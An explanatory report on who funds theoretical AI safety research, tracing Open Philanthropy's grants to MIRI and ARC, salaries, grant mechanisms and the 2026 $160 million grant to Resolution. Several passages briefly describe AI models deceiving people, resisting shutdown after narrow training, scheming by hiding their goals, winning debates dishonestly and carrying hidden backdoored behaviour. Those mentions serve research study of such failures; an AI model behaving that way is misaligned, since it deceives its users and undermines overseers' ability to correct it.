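# Funding for theoretical AI safety research: who pays, how much, and how much has been argued to be needed

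## What is theoretical AI safety research, and what does it spend money on?

Theoretical AI safety research uses mathematics and conceptual analysis to study when people can trust an AI system to do what they want. It is a branch of AI alignment, the wider effort to make AI systems, including very capable ones, pursue what their developers and users intend. For most of its history, a few donors funded it through small grants. The main ones were the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and the Long-Term Future Fund, which distributes money from many smaller donors. In 2026 Open Philanthropy, by then renamed Coefficient Giving, awarded $160 million to one new nonprofit, Resolution, according to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*.

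Alignment is a problem because developers train modern AI models rather than writing their behaviour line by line. In training, an algorithm adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until the model's outputs score well on the training examples. Developers can't read from the weights what the model will do in a situation unlike those examples. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit in Berkeley, worries that powerful models could try to manipulate and deceive people, and describes the goal as training them to be helpful and honest instead.

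Empirical research approaches this with experiments on trained models. For example, researchers can give a language model extra training on one narrow antisocial task, then ask it unrelated questions to see whether it misbehaves elsewhere. It may well do so, and Arb Research, a consultancy that reviews the field every year, lists deception, harmful advice and resistance to shutdown among the effects.

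Theoretical AI safety research mainly produces definitions, theorems or conceptual analysis, with or without supporting experiments. One question it studies is whether someone can work out a neural network's average output from its weights alone, with less computation than it takes to run the network on many random inputs. Random sampling is slow, since halving the error takes about four times as many runs. It also misses rare events. A model that does something catastrophic on one input in a billion will almost certainly look harmless in a test of a million random inputs.

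The Alignment Research Center's (ARC) *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes an algorithm that outperforms sampling for a simple kind of neural network, the multilayer perceptron. It estimates the network's mean output, to within a chosen error, when the inputs follow a bell curve. The algorithm starts from the known statistics of the inputs and computes how each layer changes them. Its advantage over sampling holds on average over random weights. Training adds structure to the weights, and ARC does not yet fully understand how to handle that structure in even one non-trivial example.

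### The main lines of theory

Agent foundations is the mathematical study of what agents, goals, optimisation and decisions are. It began largely at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, whose researchers asked, for instance, how an agent should reason about a world that contains it, and when it can trust a rewritten version of itself. One well-known result is logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. Gillen's motive for the work, given in *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*, is that most engineers can reason precisely about situations they have never seen, while people who build AI cannot. Gillen's team of five continues the MIRI tradition and is currently working on concepts, trust and the foundations of game theory.

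Singular learning theory, developed by the mathematician Sumio Watanabe, starts from the fact that many different settings of a network's weights can produce the same behaviour. The sets of equally good settings have corners and crossings, called "singularities", whose geometry affects which solution a learning process tends to reach. Timaeus, a nonprofit of about 20 people in the spring of 2026, uses the theory to measure how a model responds to small changes in its training data, which reveals structure inside the model. It also runs the same calculation backwards to choose data that will produce a desired structure. *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety* (Hoogland, 2025) compares today's AI to early steam engines, which people needed a science to run safely.

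ARC's own line of research is called heuristic arguments. *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025) illustrates the original motive with a model that predicts what a bank's security camera will show. If a burglar tampers with the camera, the model may predict a peaceful picture even though its internal state reflects that the picture no longer matches the room. ARC wanted a way to get the model to report this mismatch. It now looks for explanations of a network's behaviour that fall short of proof but yield numerical predictions. In *Returning to ARC*, Paul Christiano, who came back as ARC's director in 2026, bases the plan on two bets, that everything a computation does has a good explanation and that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the behaviour was. He thinks the first is very likely and gives the second less than even odds.

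Computational mechanics studies how systems store and process information. Adam Shai and Paul Riechers founded Simplex to apply it to transformers, the networks behind language models. Simplex (2025) explains that a model predicting the next symbol in a sequence should track the probability that the sequence's source is in each of its hidden states. With three hidden states, each set of probabilities can be plotted as a point in a triangle, and for one simple source the theory predicts that these points form a fractal. The researchers trained a transformer only on the symbols and found the fractal in its internal activity. The Astera Institute supports the work (Mahalingam, 2025, *Understanding intelligence*).

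Vanessa Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda aims to prove that a method of aligning an AI works under fully stated assumptions. Classical learning theory generally assumes that one of the hypotheses the learner considers is true of its environment. This fails when the environment contains other agents as complicated as the learner. Kosoy's "infra-Bayesianism" tries to avoid this assumption by reasoning with sets of probability distributions instead of single ones. Kosoy's overview, *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), also proposes a protocol by which an AI would learn a user's values and act on them. The group behind the agenda, the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory (CORAL), split off from the Israeli nonprofit ALTER in 2025 (ALTER, 2025).

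In debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers before a weaker judge, in the hope that a lie is harder to defend than the truth. Research on debate uses tools from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the computing resources they take and has long studied how a weak checker can test the claims of a much stronger prover. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has made debate part of its research agenda. UK AISI's *Learning Theory* describes two gaps in this work. One protocol, prover-estimator debate, secures a property such as honesty in all but a small fraction of cases, and where the stakes are high a single failure may be too many. The proofs also concern an equilibrium, in which neither debater gains by changing strategy, and a real training run may never reach one.

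Resolution, which researchers from AISI and Timaeus founded in 2026, combines several of these lines of research. It hopes to prove that certain training methods make unsafe behaviour tolerably rare given enough training time and data. Such "asymptotic guarantees" exist for some learning algorithms, but not for neural networks. Resolution does not expect to prove them for neural networks either, but it wants to prove them under simplifying assumptions and then bring training in practice as close to those assumptions as it can.

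### Where theory shades into experiment

Any figure for theory funding depends on which of these groups it counts. Shallow Review's *Theory*, a page in the online edition of Arb Research's 2025 review, lists nine agendas, including agent foundations, heuristic explanations, asymptotic guarantees and Kosoy's work. It omits Timaeus and Simplex. The review puts singular learning theory, which Timaeus works on, under *Learning dynamics and developmental interpretability* and Simplex under *Representation structure and geometry*, both in its section on looking inside trained models.

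That choice is defensible, since both groups run many experiments. But Simplex trained its transformer to check a shape it had already derived, and that kind of experiment serves the theory. Timaeus has advertised separate posts for a "theorist", who proves theorems, and an "experimentalist", who works on models with more than ten billion weights, though it expects many of its best candidates to fit neither description neatly. AISI's agenda includes requests for both proofs and measurements, sometimes within one problem.

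Two counts are therefore useful. The narrow count covers only the nine agendas, and the wide count adds Timaeus, Simplex and the whole of Resolution, which employs theorists and experimenters on one budget. The wide count is much larger. Shallow Review lists 1 to 10 full-time people under *Heuristic explanations*, the entry for ARC's line of work, and 10 to 50 under each of the two headings that include Timaeus and Simplex, though other groups share those headings. These are rough ranges from a review that spent about two hours on each entry. Even the wide count is small compared with the more than 500 people who Arb Research estimates are adjusting models' outputs, mostly in companies' post-training teams.

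### What the money buys

Theorists need little equipment. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), for example, can reject most proposed algorithms on paper, without building them, by finding a plausible story in which they fail. Most of the money goes to salaries, which have risen fast. The table draws on four job advertisements: two from Timaeus, ARC's *Researcher (expression of interest)*, and Resolution's *Research Scientist, Philosophy Program*.

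| Employer and date | Posts | Yearly pay |
|---|---|---|
| Timaeus, 2025 | Researchers and engineers, remote | $70,000–140,000 |
| Timaeus, spring 2026 | Researchers and engineers, remote or at a hub | $80,000–200,000 |
| Alignment Research Center, 2025 | Researchers, Berkeley | $150,000–400,000 for most |
| Resolution, autumn 2026 | Research scientists, Berkeley | $236,000–930,000 |

The rows are not strictly comparable, because the top of Resolution's scale is for very senior people and Berkeley is expensive. Remote engineers at Resolution start at $141,000, according to Effective Altruism Opportunities Board's *Research Engineer*. Still, before overheads, a million dollars would have paid seven Timaeus researchers at the top of the 2025 scale, and it pays four at the bottom of Resolution's. Resolution says it pays well above nonprofit and academic norms because it competes for staff with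 companies whose equity it cannot match.

Salaries leave out travel, administration and the employer's other costs. Kosoy's *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents* reports that CORAL, with two researchers, spent about $400,000 in a year including these costs, or roughly $200,000 per researcher. The money came from five sources, and some of it went to Kosoy personally.

Newcomers cost less. Iliad, an umbrella organisation for applied mathematics in alignment, runs a three-month research fellowship in London. It pays fellows $6,000 a month for travel and housing, or $18,000 in total, according to its announcement of its autumn 2026 programmes. Fellows need a doctorate or postdoctoral experience in mathematics, physics or a related field, and Effective Altruism Opportunities Board's *Iliad Fellowship* adds that Iliad helps them seek a further 6 to 24 months of funding from donors. Iliad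 also pays each participant in its three- or four-week taught courses $5,000. These sums exclude the cost of teaching, mentors and rooms. ARC uses visits of one to three months as a trial, and expects to offer a permanent place to between a third and a half of its visitors. Much of the remaining spending goes on conferences and staff retreats, which Timaeus holds twice a year.

The newest expense is AI itself. Companies charge for their models by the token, a word or piece of a word that the model reads or writes. Timaeus already has AI assistants do calculations, write code and run experiments, and finds that checking their work is now the main bottleneck. ARC has been looking for an engineer to lead its automation. Resolution expects most of its impact to come from automated alignment research, in which AI systems do much of the proving, coding and experimenting. It has budgeted for tokens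 and for the specialised chips that small and medium-sized experiments require. Because spending on tokens can grow much faster than an organisation can hire, the number of available theorists no longer firmly limits what a theory group can spend.

### How the grants work

A general support grant lets the recipient spend the money on anything within its mission. A project grant pays for one piece of work, so a group that relies on project grants has trouble offering long-term jobs. In January 2026, Timaeus was recruiting on contracts paying $50 to $100 an hour because the grants funding the posts lasted only six months to a year, according to its *Research Scientist and Research Engineer Roles*. It could not promise work beyond that until it received new funding. Kosoy sought about one year of funding for a third researcher on the fundraising site Manifund and raised nothing.

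Groups can also struggle while they wait for funding decisions. When Simplex made an early appeal for funding, it had two staff and a two-year plan. While its founders waited for a decision from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which organises grant rounds funded mainly by Tallinn, they had $30,000 in the fund's smaller "speculation grants", as Shai wrote at the time. A multi-year award spares a group some of this waiting, but commits the donor before the results are known. Donors can limit that risk by attaching conditions. For example, $52 million of Resolution's grant depends on its hiring and its need for computing.

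Some funders publish a call for proposals, which names the topics they want to fund and invites anyone suitable to apply. UK AISI does this through its Alignment Project, with awards of up to £1 million and occasionally more. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* announced a contribution to the same fund, whose topics include computational complexity and game theory. A call can reach academics the donors have never met, but applicants have to fit their ideas to the listed topics.

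In regranting, a donor lets a chosen person or organisation give away part of the money on their own judgement. This helps when they can judge which theoretical work is promising and the donor can't. Resolution's grant includes a small regranting budget for alignment research outside the organisation, so Resolution will decide whether to fund some outside researchers while also competing with other groups to recruit researchers.

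## How did Open Philanthropy decide which theory to fund, up to 2025?

Most of Open Philanthropy's grant recommendations went to Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Good Ventures supplied more than half of philanthropic money for AI safety, according to *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety*, which Benjamin Todd wrote after helping to choose grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund. A theory group that Open Philanthropy turned down therefore had few other places to ask for a large sum.

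### The 2016 review of MIRI

In 2016 MIRI was spending about $2 million a year and worked mainly on agent foundations, outside mainstream academia. Few people were clearly qualified to judge its research, so Open Philanthropy set up its own review of five results from the previous 18 months. MIRI picked the results it considered especially noteworthy. Open Philanthropy asked it to favour work by newer staff, to learn what one more hire would contribute. Older work might also have involved Paul Christiano, one of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers.

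Four of the five results were about uncertainty over unproved mathematical statements. They were a draft by Kosoy on "optimal predictors", two papers by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues, and logical induction, which MIRI had not yet written up. The fifth, a paper by Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, was about how a computer system can reason reliably about computations like its own.

Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, served as advisers, and two of them read each of the four written papers. Open Philanthropy also commissioned reviews from seven computer science professors and one graduate student, whose names it kept private. Logical induction got less scrutiny because MIRI wanted it kept confidential. Only Christiano and Daniel Dewey, an Open Philanthropy programme officer, heard a presentation on it and wrote reviews. Dewey also spent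 about 100 hours trying to understand how MIRI's agenda could make advanced AI safer. Staff and advisers then met for a day to compare impressions.

The reviewers mostly found the papers technically nontrivial but unimpressive, but the outside reviewer of Fallenstein and Kumar's paper thought relatively few computer scientists could have written it. Kosoy's draft got very mixed reviews. Open Philanthropy compared the whole output to what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without supervision. Its advisers thought a supervised student would have produced substantially more.

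The advisers also generally doubted that solving MIRI's problems would be crucial for reducing the risks from AI, though some thought it could help. They strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to be useful if AI transformed society within 20 years through deep learning, the training of large neural networks. Deep learning has since produced all the leading AI models, so their doubts apply to the field today.

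MIRI had predicted that reviewers would probably be unimpressed, whether or not MIRI had made real progress, unless they discussed the work for much longer than they had time to. If MIRI was right, the poor reviews are weak evidence about the research. But then a donor has no practical way to tell good theory from bad. Open Philanthropy saw no compelling alternative to the reviews beyond the long conversations it was already having.

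Open Philanthropy considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, enough for four to six more full-time researchers, but gave $500,000 for one year. It thought it could justify any yearly amount from nothing to $1.5 million, and chose this one to signal substantial but limited approval. It expected to give similar amounts to strong academic researchers, though not the very strongest. MIRI (2016) announced the grant as the largest it had received so far and hoped that, with other donations, it could double its research team.

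Open Philanthropy still gave MIRI a grant partly because it did not fully trust its own verdict. Of the advisers, Christiano had thought about these problems the longest and tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI, perhaps because he understood the work better. Other donors were also unlikely to support research this unusual, so the grant could do a lot of good if the research proved valuable.

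The remaining reasons had less to do with the papers. MIRI had written in depth about the problem of giving AI the right values as early as 2001, when few others had. It had drawn people into the field and given early support to two other organisations that Open Philanthropy now funded. Its staff had also spent much time on the review, and Open Philanthropy wanted to compensate them for it. However, Open Philanthropy thought MIRI's undiplomatic communication had often made mainstream researchers more dismissive of the problem. It warned that it would probably stop renewing its support in two or three years without a stronger case for the research.

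### Larger grants, then none

Open Philanthropy gave MIRI more money sooner than it had planned. In October 2017 it awarded $3.75 million over three years, largely because of one very positive review of logical induction, according to Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)*. The reviewer was a machine learning researcher whom the field regarded as outstanding, and nobody of comparable standing had been so enthusiastic about MIRI's work before. Open Philanthropy was still sceptical given the balance of its advisers' opinions, but it had become more confident that the research had a real chance of being extremely valuable.

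Open Philanthropy had also made several more AI grants by then, and worried less that a large one would look like a special endorsement of MIRI. The new grant was $1.25 million a year, not far below the amount it had rejected in 2016. The result that led to the change was the one that no outside academic had reviewed the first time, which shows that a verdict on a small theory group can depend heavily on which papers the reviewers see.

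Open Philanthropy now aimed to cover about half of MIRI's budget. In *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017), MIRI told its other donors that Open Philanthropy was open to paying more if MIRI spent more, as long as other sources covered at least half of the budget.

A committee of staff and trusted outside advisers set the amounts of the next two grants. From 2019 it did this for several large grantees connected with effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good. According to Open Philanthropy's *Committee for Effective Altruism Support*, members read material from each organisation, discussed it, and voted separately on how to divide a fixed budget, part of which they could vote to save. The average of their votes determined each grant.

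Open Philanthropy used this procedure in 2019 to grant MIRI $2,652,500 over two years, including a later addition, according to its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)*. In 2020 it used the same procedure to grant $7,703,750, and explained the decision in two short paragraphs. Both times it wrote that it saw the basic case for and against MIRI much as before.

| Grant to MIRI | Amount | Length | Average per year | Main stated basis |
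|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $500,000 | 1 year | $500,000 | Review of five results, and MIRI's wider influence |
| 2017 | $3,750,000 | 3 years | $1,250,000 | A very positive review of logical induction |
| 2019 | $2,652,500 | 2 years | $1,326,250 | Average of committee votes |
| 2020 | $7,703,750 | 2 years | $3,851,875 | Average of committee votes |

The four grants total about $14.6 million, more than half of it from the last one. Open Philanthropy published less of its reasoning as the grants grew, so the larger amounts are poor evidence that it had come to think better of agent foundations. MIRI had also grown much bigger, with yearly spending that peaked at $7.7 million in 2020, almost four times its budget at the time of the first review. MIRI (2020) calculated that the new grant and the rest of the 2019 grant would cover about 60 per cent of its expected budget for two years, more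 than the half that Open Philanthropy had aimed for in 2017.

Open Philanthropy wrote that it was highly uncertain how large these grants should be, and that other donors sometimes assumed it had investigated the recipients more deeply than it had. Outsiders would have had difficulty checking MIRI's research, because MIRI had begun to keep it private by default for fear of speeding up dangerous AI.

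Moskovitz and Tuna paid for the whole 2020 grant, although MIRI announced that $1.46 million of it came through a partnership with Ben Delo, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX. Open Philanthropy abandoned the partnership after prosecutors charged Delo, and never received any money from him.

MIRI's change of direction largely explains why the series ended. It began scaling back its alignment research in late 2020 and 2021, and in 2023 it turned to public communication and policy. MIRI (2024) said that alignment research, including its own, had moved far too slowly to prevent disaster, and that governments needed to suspend work on the most advanced AI. MIRI did not need to raise money for several years because of the support it received in 2020 and 2021 and its smaller research programme. It still expected to have $16 million at the end of 2024, enough for just over two years.

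In a discussion of MIRI's 2025 fundraiser (MIRI, 2025), Duncan Sabien, a MIRI employee, gave his personal view of what the earlier money had bought. He called the agent foundations team a clear success whose ideas had become basic to discussions of agency. He thought an ambitious research push in 2020 and 2021, which coincided with the largest grant, had been the right bet but had produced essentially nothing. Sabien is hardly a neutral judge, so his low opinion of the later results is more informative than his praise for the earlier ones.

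MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reported that Moskovitz returned as a donor in early 2026, giving $10 million. By then MIRI mainly worked to warn the public and policymakers about superintelligent AI, so the gift is weak evidence of his view of theory.

### Theory after MIRI

In November 2022 Open Philanthropy gave ARC $1.25 million over two years in general support, following an earlier grant that March. The award text, a few lines reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *Alignment Research Center — General Support (November 2022)*, describes ARC's focus as techniques that developers could adopt in existing machine learning systems and that would still work in future ones. This focus probably appealed to Open Philanthropy, which had criticised MIRI in 2016 for having very little practical experience with machine learning. The grant came to $625,000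 a year, about a sixth of the yearly rate of MIRI's 2020 grant.

Support for technical safety research as a whole then fell, apart from one category. 22tom (2024), in *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding*, sorted the grants in Open Philanthropy's public database by topic. The total for 2024, as of late October, was $28 million. Evaluations, which test what AI models can do and how they behave, took 68 per cent of that, mostly through a call for proposals on benchmarks for language models. Without evaluations, the yearly totals were:

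| Year | Technical safety grants, excluding evaluations |
|---|---|
| 2022 | $62.1 million |
| 2023 | $43.4 million |
| 2024 (projected) | $10.8 million |

That is a fall of about 83 per cent in two years. 22tom spent only a few hours on the analysis, classified most grants by name alone, and warned that there were definitely errors. Even so, the classification errors would have to be very large to account for the whole fall.

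The figures cover all technical research and don't show that Open Philanthropy singled out theory. In late 2022 it had temporarily paused most new grants on long-term risks while it reconsidered how good a project had to be to deserve money. Todd adds that it probably underfunded technical safety partly because it had trouble hiring people to assess the grants. The large share for evaluations also suggests that the topics of its calls strongly influenced where the money went, so the topics chosen for the next call mattered to theorists.

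Some theory money also came through Open Philanthropy's capacity-building programme, which aims to bring people into a field and help them develop. Good Ventures lists one such grant, of $200,000 to an organisation called Epistea, for the 2025 ILIAD conference on theoretical alignment research. Open Philanthropy's *Funding for work that builds capacity to address risks from transformative AI* states that the programme is not mainly for direct research, though many of its grants pay for some. Theorists could get money from it to hold a meeting, but a group that wanted several years of salaries for proving theorems generally had to seek funding elsewhere.

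### The areas Good Ventures left

In 2024 Good Ventures decided to leave a few causes, which made up less than 5 per cent of its yearly giving, and, by default, not to enter new ones. Moskovitz explained that every unusual cause took some of his attention and energy as well as money, which he found harder to justify where he lacked conviction. He also felt responsible for whatever his money supported, even when someone else had chosen the grant. He hoped that other donors would take over the work.

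Because of these exits, MIRI could no longer get funding from Good Ventures. Todd counts it, along with the discussion site LessWrong and several related organisations, as part of a "rationality community" that Good Ventures had recently stopped funding. Todd mentions agent foundations separately. Good Ventures had not ruled the subject out, but most of the work fell below its funding bar, the minimum expected benefit it required of a grant. A strong enough proposal in agent foundations could in principle still win a grant, unless it came from MIRI.

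Todd's report is brief, and he doesn't name the rejected groups or give the reasons for their rejection. He was well placed to know which organisations were short of money, but he was advising a different funder. He also thought that Open Philanthropy could be wrong and that some of the rejected work might deserve support. In October 2025 Good Ventures became open again to funding a few subjects, including the moral status of AI systems, but Open Philanthropy announced no change for agent foundations.

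### The 2025 call for proposals

Open Philanthropy gave its clearest account of how it ranked theory against other work in February 2025, when it invited proposals for technical safety research. It expected to spend about $40 million over five months, and more if the applications were good enough. The $40 million was almost four times 22tom's projection for all of 2024, excluding evaluations. Grants would typically range from $50,000 to $5 million, and applicants began with a 300-word statement.

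Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025) lists 21 research areas. Open Philanthropy starred eight as favourites and marked three with a dagger to warn of a high bar, advising applicants to avoid those three if they had a choice. Seven of the eight favourites consist mainly of experiments on language models, such as searching for inputs that make a model break its developer's rules, or testing whether safety training can remove bad behaviour that researchers have hidden in a model.

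Four areas had room for theory, and the accompanying guide by Open Philanthropy (2025) set conditions for each.

| Area | Rank | What a theorist could propose | Conditions or preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimating rare misbehaviour from a model's internals | Favourite | Ways to estimate probabilities too small to measure by sampling | Preferably, checks in cases where sampling is still feasible |
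| Inductive biases | Unmarked | Theories of what networks tend to learn and when they generalise badly | Realistic assumptions, checked against real networks |
| Conceptual clarity about AI risk | High bar | Work on agency, goals and how to recognise an agent | A strong record in philosophically difficult fields, and preferably a link to experiments |
| New approaches to aligning superintelligence | High bar | An entirely new research agenda | A strong record and a case that the central problems are tractable |

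ARC's work fitted the call best. The favourite in the table follows a paper by Wu and Hilton on rare outputs, a problem that ARC studies. Open Philanthropy recommended the area particularly to people with strong theoretical backgrounds. It was most interested in methods that use a model's internal activity, because these might work even when a behaviour is too rare for the best sampling methods to find.

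Open Philanthropy placed singular learning theory under inductive biases, the tendencies that lead a network to learn one solution rather than another when both fit its training data. It suggested studying how real deep learning differs from the idealised limits that the theory describes. It also suggested finding out how likely training is to produce scheming, in which a model hides its real goals until it can act on them. Researchers had argued about this for years with little theory to support their arguments. Open Philanthropy hoped researchers could connect theories of what training favours to theories of when scheming benefits a model.

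Agent foundations fell under conceptual clarity, where Open Philanthropy wrote only that it "may also be interested" in research on the nature of agency and intelligence. It set a high bar because the topic had "exerted an intellectual appeal out of proportion to its tractability", and because Open Philanthropy might lack the expertise to tell useful proposals from irrelevant ones. It used almost the same words about designing more transparent kinds of model, the third high-bar area, so its doubts extended beyond philosophy and mathematics.

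In 2016, Open Philanthropy treated its difficulty in judging MIRI's work as a reason to give the group some money, since the work might be better than it looked. In 2025, it treated its lack of expertise as a reason to steer applicants away. Both responses are reasonable. One grant to the only established group in a neglected field is an inexpensive way to avoid overlooking good work, whereas an open call can bring in many weak proposals that the staff can't tell from good ones. But unlike the 2016 approach, the 2025 policy makes it hard for promising work to get money in subjects where the funder lacks expertise.

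The focus on language models affected theorists differently depending on what they studied. Open Philanthropy thought researchers should, wherever possible, answer questions about today's models by experiment rather than by mathematics. It made an exception for questions that experiments alone cannot settle, such as whether any input would cause a certain behaviour, because nobody can try every input. In the area on inductive biases, it accepted only research that could feasibly apply to systems like language models. A mathematician with a theory about trained networks could meet that condition by adding a few experiments. Someone studying idealised agents, or proving theorems about learning algorithms that nobody uses to build AI, would have found it much harder. None of the 21 areas focused on the complexity theory behind debate, although the call mentioned debate as one of the methods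 that researchers could test against AI systems trying to cheat it.

Open Philanthropy gave theory a larger role in its reasoning than in its ranking. It expected many current safety techniques to break down once AI became much more capable than people, and thought the solution would probably require a more principled theory of how AI systems behave. Its main reservation was that fundamental research often takes years or decades to yield anything useful. It thought such work could still prove useful if AI progress took longer than expected, if society slowed it down, or if AI assistants did much of the remaining research. The last possibility later became central to the plans of Resolution, which the same funder backed in 2026.

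### Complaints, and the funder's reply

Some on the theory side complain that grantmakers rely too heavily on their own judgement of research, and say they should trust researchers more and ask openly for work outside the current paradigm. Open Philanthropy's 2025 call did ask for entirely new agendas, and offered planning grants of three to six months to develop them. But it also advised applicants to choose a different area if they could, which probably discouraged some of the people it was meant to attract. Open Philanthropy acknowledged that its list of areas favoured subjects its evaluators knew and was not a ranking of what mattered most. It asked readers to comment on the priorities when its staff published the guide.

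Critics of the 2024 exits argued that unusual work, including MIRI's and research on decision theory, had helped attract other large donors such as Tallinn. If so, dropping that work could reduce total AI safety funding by more than Good Ventures saved. This is plausible for Tallinn, but it is hard to check how much he would have given otherwise. Moskovitz agreed with the critics that the field relied too much on him, and saw his withdrawal from some areas as a way to make other people responsible for them.

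Grant size was a further obstacle, because many theorists work alone or in very small groups. The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which rarely competes with Open Philanthropy for applicants, observed that Open Philanthropy's safety grants were usually in the high hundreds of thousands or low millions of dollars. Individuals and small organisations that needed less had to go elsewhere. The 2025 call eased this problem by offering grants from $50,000, but only for people whose research fitted its topics.

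Coefficient Giving, Open Philanthropy's successor, suggested in its advice to other donors that they could correct its blind spots, and recalled cases in which it had wished that other funders had made different bets. It also said that many of its leading grantees wanted most of their money to come from elsewhere, so a dollar from a new donor could allow them to accept about one more from Good Ventures. Groups below Coefficient Giving's funding bar did not benefit from this. Todd guessed that many organisations in the categories Good Ventures avoided could reach only about a quarter of the philanthropic money available. He estimated that they had to clear a bar 1.5 to 3 times as high in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's round.

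## What does a $160 million grant for theory buy?

In February 2025, Open Philanthropy advised most applicants to stay away from agent foundations. Seventeen months later, now called Coefficient Giving, it backed Resolution with $160 million, its largest AI safety grant so far. That is about eleven times what MIRI received in its four grants from 2016 to 2020. It is also nearly as much as the $168 million the funder committed to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in all of 2024, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026).

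### From launch to grant

The organisation launched in June 2026 as Sequent. Three of its founders, Geoffrey Irving, Alex Holness-Tofts and Jacob Pfau, came from Britain's AISI. Irving was AISI's chief scientist and had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, where he helped establish the now standard method of training models on human ratings of their answers. The other four, Daniel Murfet, Jesse Hoogland, Stan van Wingerden and Marco Cozzi, came from Timaeus. Murfet had given up a tenured post in pure mathematics to direct research there.

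Within two weeks the founders learned that a friend's startup was already called Sequent, so they switched to Resolution. The new name refers to a method of generating proofs in logic. Resolution explained that it also refers to a technique for rewriting a shape with singularities as a smooth one.

Resolution announced the grant in the second week of July. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, called it the funder's biggest technical AI safety grant yet, and Pirate Wires (2026) put it at around four times what Elon Musk gave OpenAI when it launched as a nonprofit. Resolution says six weeks passed between the first conversation and the confirmation, so the talks must have begun by the end of May, when the organisation had a founding team and a plan but had not yet launched. By contrast, the same funder commissioned eight outside reviewers before giving MIRI $500,000 in 2016.

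### Why Coefficient Giving moved so fast

Coefficient Giving cites two main reasons for urgency. The head of its AI safety and biosecurity grantmaking thinks AI could transform society within a few years, and has shortened that estimate because of rapid technical progress and the growth of AI companies' revenue. The funder also expects a wave of new philanthropic money. Organisations take time to hire and plan, so it wants them to be large enough to use that money well when it arrives.

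Coefficient Giving has changed its procedures accordingly, so a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the investigator, and staff encourage grantees to ask for more money for computing and salaries. It more than doubled its commitments in this area to $351 million in 2025 and expected to pass $1 billion in 2026. On that forecast, Resolution would account for less than a sixth of the 2026 total.

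These reasons would apply to almost any strong safety group. The post's only sentence on Resolution mentions Irving's leadership and "rigorous alignment research" but doesn't explain why theory now deserves so much more funding than before. One plausible explanation is that AI got better at mathematics. The 2025 call had suggested that slow fundamental research could still be worthwhile if AI assistants did much of the work. By the launch, AI systems could write and run experiments, and one had disproved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, a famous problem in geometry. Resolution cited both developments as reasons to start now.

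The grant is therefore weak evidence that Coefficient Giving now trusts theory in general. It may simply trust this team, whose leader had worked on alignment at two frontier labs and in a government.

### What Resolution plans to do

The founders know of no line of research that is very likely to succeed by itself, so they plan to pursue several and hope that at least one works. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Irving named six initial lines: learning theory, scalable oversight, complexity theory, personas, agent foundations and philosophy. Scalable oversight covers methods, including debate, for supervising AI systems whose work people can no longer check unaided. Research on personas is about why a model's traits occur together, so that training it to write insecure code can also lead it to praise dictators.

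Funding six programmes raises the chance that at least one succeeds. If each had a 10 per cent chance of success, and they succeeded or failed independently, that chance would be 1 − 0.9⁶, or about 47 per cent. Both assumptions are illustrative, and the second is too generous. The programmes share a leader, a funder and a heavy reliance on automation, so a single mistake could ruin several of them.

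Irving hopes to show, in a simplified setting, that one training method works and another fails, and then to persuade AI companies to try the better one on their own systems. He also wants to find obstacles, like one that appeared in experiments at OpenAI, where Beth Barnes had people argue for opposite answers to physics problems before a judge who did not know the answer. A dishonest debater could win with a long, complicated argument whose flaw neither side could locate. The honest debater could say only that there was probably a mistake somewhere. Irving thinks the same problem could defeat any method in which AI systems supervise one another, and says nobody has a good solution.

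He would also like to see a simple mathematical model of a loop that AI companies already use, in which a model generates data and is then trained on it. The mathematics should reproduce known oddities such as subliminal learning. In subliminal learning, for example, a model with a preference for owls writes lists of numbers, and a second model trained on those numbers picks up the preference. Researchers could use a theory of how traits spread this way to work out which training methods would preserve good traits.

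In this kind of work, people would choose the definitions and questions, and AI systems would propose conjectures, search for proofs and counterexamples, and run numerical experiments. Irving expects theory to be easier to automate than experimental research because a proof is either valid or not, which gives the AI a clear target. The founders also plan to test theories against experiments to catch false progress, but they are not confident that automation will work in time.

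A few research directors, who report to Irving, have wide freedom over the direction, hiring and culture of their programmes. The founders hope this will keep the focus of small teams. The choice of programmes also depends on who joins. Philosophy was not among the five areas in the launch announcement, but by September Resolution was recruiting philosophers to study, among other things, what honesty means for a model and which conceptual work people should hand over to AI.

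Whether money can speed any of this up depends on what the field lacks. Irving thinks that very few people have seriously tried to build theories of alignment and that the missing definitions may be fairly shallow. If so, strong mathematicians with good tools might make progress in six months or a year. If the problem requires decades of deep theory, even $160 million will probably not produce an answer before superintelligence, which he expects within two or three years.

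### The cost per person

The launch announcement set a target of 40 to 80 full-time staff in two years, with a midpoint of 60. The grant money per person depends on how long the grant has to last, which neither Resolution's announcement nor Coefficient Giving's post states. The post does give terms for two other large grants: more than $70 million over two years to Redwood Research, a technical safety lab, and $68 million over three years to Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. Two to three years is therefore a reasonable assumption for this grant.

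| Money counted | Per person-year over two years | Per person-year over three years |
|---|---|---|
| Base grant, $108 million | $0.90 million | $0.60 million |
| Base and conditional money, $160 million | $1.33 million | $0.89 million |

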